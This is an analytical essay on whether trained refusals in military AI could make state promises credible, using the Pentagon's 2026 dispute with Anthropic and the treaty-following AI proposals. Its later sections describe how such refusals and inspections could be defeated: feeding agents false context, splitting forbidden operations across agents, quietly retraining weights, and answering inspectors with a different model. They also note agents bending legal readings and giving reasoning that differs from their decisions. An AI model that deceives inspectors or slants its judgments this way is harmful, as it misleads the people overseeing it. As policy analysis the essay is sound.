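There are good reasons to restrict a model differently for different users. Someone who defends a power grid needs to know how an attack on it would work, while the same question from a stranger is alarming. But a foreign government that tests the public version and gets a refusal cannot tell from that how the American government's version would respond.

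### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over contract limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic's terms barred its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's account of a later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

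A contract can't stop an officer from typing a forbidden request. Whether Claude would have helped depended on its training and on any filters around it. If the department had broken the contract, Anthropic could have sued or stopped supplying new versions.

The department worried about limits in the model as well as those in the contract. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Lawfare reports that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails built into the product. That fear is understandable, because nobody can find such a guardrail by reading a model's weights as a lawyer would read a contract. The department might have discovered one only when the model refused an order.

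Yet the incident Michael cited was a dispute between people, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch. By the time a federal court in California ruled in August, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked back-door access to Claude once it was running in a national security system.

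That court set aside one of the department's two designations of Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. It answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority is right that the department would depend on its supplier. The department could test one version thoroughly and keep it, but would fall behind, like an air force flying F-35s with old mission data.

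Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The exclusion stands for now, and the court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

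This gives foreign governments little reason to hope that American companies will restrain the American military. The department could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could stop buying from the company. The dissenting judge, Henderson, warned that a replacement supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier's limits therefore bind the government only if the supplier is willing to lose the business and no capable rival will take it.

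### A promise that enforces itself

Some researchers have proposed that governments voluntarily accept limits on their own AI. The idea began with domestic law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. These agents, which would carry out computer tasks as competently as human experts, would be loyal to the people they work for but would refuse orders to break the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with official power.

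Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to promises between states. Two governments would agree on a text, and each would build its agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach the text. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, consider what they might mean and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. The text could be an informal joint statement instead of a binding treaty, since agents could treat either as binding.

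A state could use this method to make a non-use commitment. For example, a state that promised never to sabotage another country's power grid would train all its AI systems to refuse to help with such an attack, whoever gave the order.

The best argument for training AI agents to refuse orders to break a treaty is that refusals could restore some of the resistance lost when agents replace officials. A government that wants to break a treaty today needs officials to carry out the plan. Some may object or talk to the press, and others may fear foreign sanctions or prosecution under the next government. An agent loyal only to its government has none of these reasons to hesitate. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which machines agreed to cheat much more often than people did. Rivals would therefore have less reason to trust a government that had handed its work to obedient machines.

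Refusals throughout a government's systems might also be hard to override quietly. Leaders would have to order people to retrain the models, test them and install them, which would take time and let more people into the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4.

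If only three people know, it is about 3 per cent.

A government could deliberately increase the number of people who would have to know if a restriction were removed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how its developer intends it to behave. The government would then have to go through a public process to change the specification. It could also require an audit whenever someone removed a guarantee, and limit access to any model that lacked such a guarantee.

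### Getting round the refusals

Even with the weights intact, an agent's decision depends on what its users tell it. An official could falsely claim that the other country had attacked first, or that the operation was an exercise. Patell and Guest discuss the same problem in weapons designed to fire only after an enemy attack, since their owner could fake evidence of an attack. They think a geofence would be easier to protect, because it only has to establish where the weapon is.

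An official could also divide a forbidden operation among many agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that each agent might judge its own part lawful, even if it recognised that the combined result would be unlawful.

The agent's legal judgment is another weakness. Common training methods reward answers that people like, so an agent might strain its reading of a treaty to favour its own government. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its decision, which makes the decision hard to audit. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the proposal for assuming that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves considered the agents of 2025 too unreliable to use directly in this role, but expected better ones.

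Useful research can also have military results. A model that refuses to design a weapon might still help discover a material or manufacturing method that engineers could use to build one without the model's help. Training the model to refuse all such research would deprive the government of much of the model's value.

### One state as maker, holder and key-holder

A PAL restrains a soldier because someone else has the code. But a state that trains refusals into its own AI decides what the limits are, holds the model's weights and can order new training, so the refusals bind it no more than the Minuteman's all-zero code bound the missile crews.

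Buying the model from a private company would formally separate the roles, but a rival might not believe they were separate. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a privately owned laboratory, as an extension of American state power. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, such a writer could also argue that American companies restrain their government only as long as it lets them.

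Trained refusals could still stop an officer or an agency from using AI in ways the country's leaders had forbidden. They would give a rival country some protection against a rogue general, as a PAL does.

The argument about time and people is much weaker against the leaders themselves. Removing refusals from a model takes little time or money for someone who holds its weights. Spreading the restriction across 500 systems adds little if they all run copies of one model, because a small team could alter a single copy and distribute it like any other update. Leaders who needed the forbidden use only once could install the altered model on one system and leave the other 499 unchanged. The number of people who knew about the change might then be closer to three than to 50.

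Patell and Guest's mathematical model shows when a promise of this kind would hold. Let V be what a state gains by breaking the promise, and m the cost that it incurs only if it does so, such as damage to its reputation. Even a state inclined to exploit its advantage keeps the promise if

V ≤ m.

Retraining and delay would add a little to m. If m came to the equivalent of $1 billion, the promise would hold as long as V, the gain from breaking it, was no more than $1 billion. But Patell and Guest consider AI powerful enough to let one country threaten another's survival, so V could be far larger.

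Spending heavily on building the refusals would not solve this. The money is gone whether or not the state later keeps its word, so it does not increase m. A state that planned to cheat would also be willing to spend it to keep its rival from attacking in the meantime.

A weak promise may nevertheless be useful if the rival is unsure what to expect. In the same model, a rival can start a war early, at a cost c, or wait and risk a larger loss L. If it puts the chance of that loss at p, war is the better choice only when p × L is greater than c, or

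p > c/L.

Suppose war would be 30 per cent as bad for the rival as being dominated. The rival would attack if it thought domination more than 30 per cent likely. A promise that lowered its estimate from 35 to 25 per cent would prevent the war, even if the rival still largely distrusted the promise. This is the most persuasive case for trained refusals between states, but it works only if the rival has some reason to believe the refusals exist.

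A state could try to strengthen the promise by making its AI impossible to override. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, and that this encourages governments to delegate more to them. It warns that removing people from decisions could be disastrous if, say, a nuclear submarine's warning system gave a false alarm. Patell and Guest add that developers need to be able to change an AI's goals to reduce the risk of accidents.

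Another possibility is to let someone else hold the hardware. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would restore the separation that makes a PAL work, though the United States might retake the chips by force if it were powerful enough. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

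### What another state would have to check

To rely on a rival's trained refusals, a state would need to know that the rival was running the exact weights both sides had approved and that it had no other model capable enough for the forbidden use.

Inspectors can't establish the first point by asking the model questions. Fable 5's servers already send some questions to a different model, and Anthropic discloses this. A government could do the same secretly, using the approved model to answer inspectors and another to answer its own officials.

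Inspectors would do better to compare hashes, the short numbers that manufacturers also use to check firmware. Both sides would record the hash of the approved weights. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so an inspector with access to the stored file could detect the change. This is easy to do today, but the processors may be running a different file from the one on the disk.

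Some AI chips can help an inspector by signing a report of the software they have loaded. The inspector then has to trust the chip's designer and the secrecy of the key inside the chip. If China checked American systems this way, it would have to trust Nvidia, despite the Chinese regulator's suspicions about back doors. The American government would also physically hold the chips, so its laboratories could try to extract a key.

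Inspectors would need a way to do all this without keeping a copy of the weights. A rival that obtained them would have a leading model for free and could remove its refusals. Maas and Olasunkanmi see a precedent in secure facilities where companies have let foreign governments inspect source code without handing it over. A rival could examine an approved model in such a facility, but would still have to confirm that the same model was running elsewhere.

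Random inspections could help find altered models at declared sites, but they would miss any running at undeclared ones. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 servers and 100 of them run an altered model. If inspectors choose 200 servers at random and can reliably check each one, they have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that runs the altered model.

Large undeclared sites are hard to hide because training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity. Maas and Olasunkanmi list power-grid data, chip tracking and ordinary espionage among the ways to find a secret data centre. These methods might reveal a second training programme. Patell and Guest still think it would be extremely difficult to verify that no unknown models exist, and that doing so might require intrusive tracking of computing power throughout the United States.

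Finding an altered copy of an approved model would be even harder, because making one does not require a second training programme. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state could run the copy on a small group of chips that would not stand out among those it uses for other work, and no current inspection method could rule this out.

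Inspectors would also have to return whenever the state adopted a new model. Developers can release models within months of each other, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether a treaty could require models that work on AI research to build the same restrictions into their successors. They warn that enforcing this might mean giving those models so much authority and network access that they became dangerous themselves.
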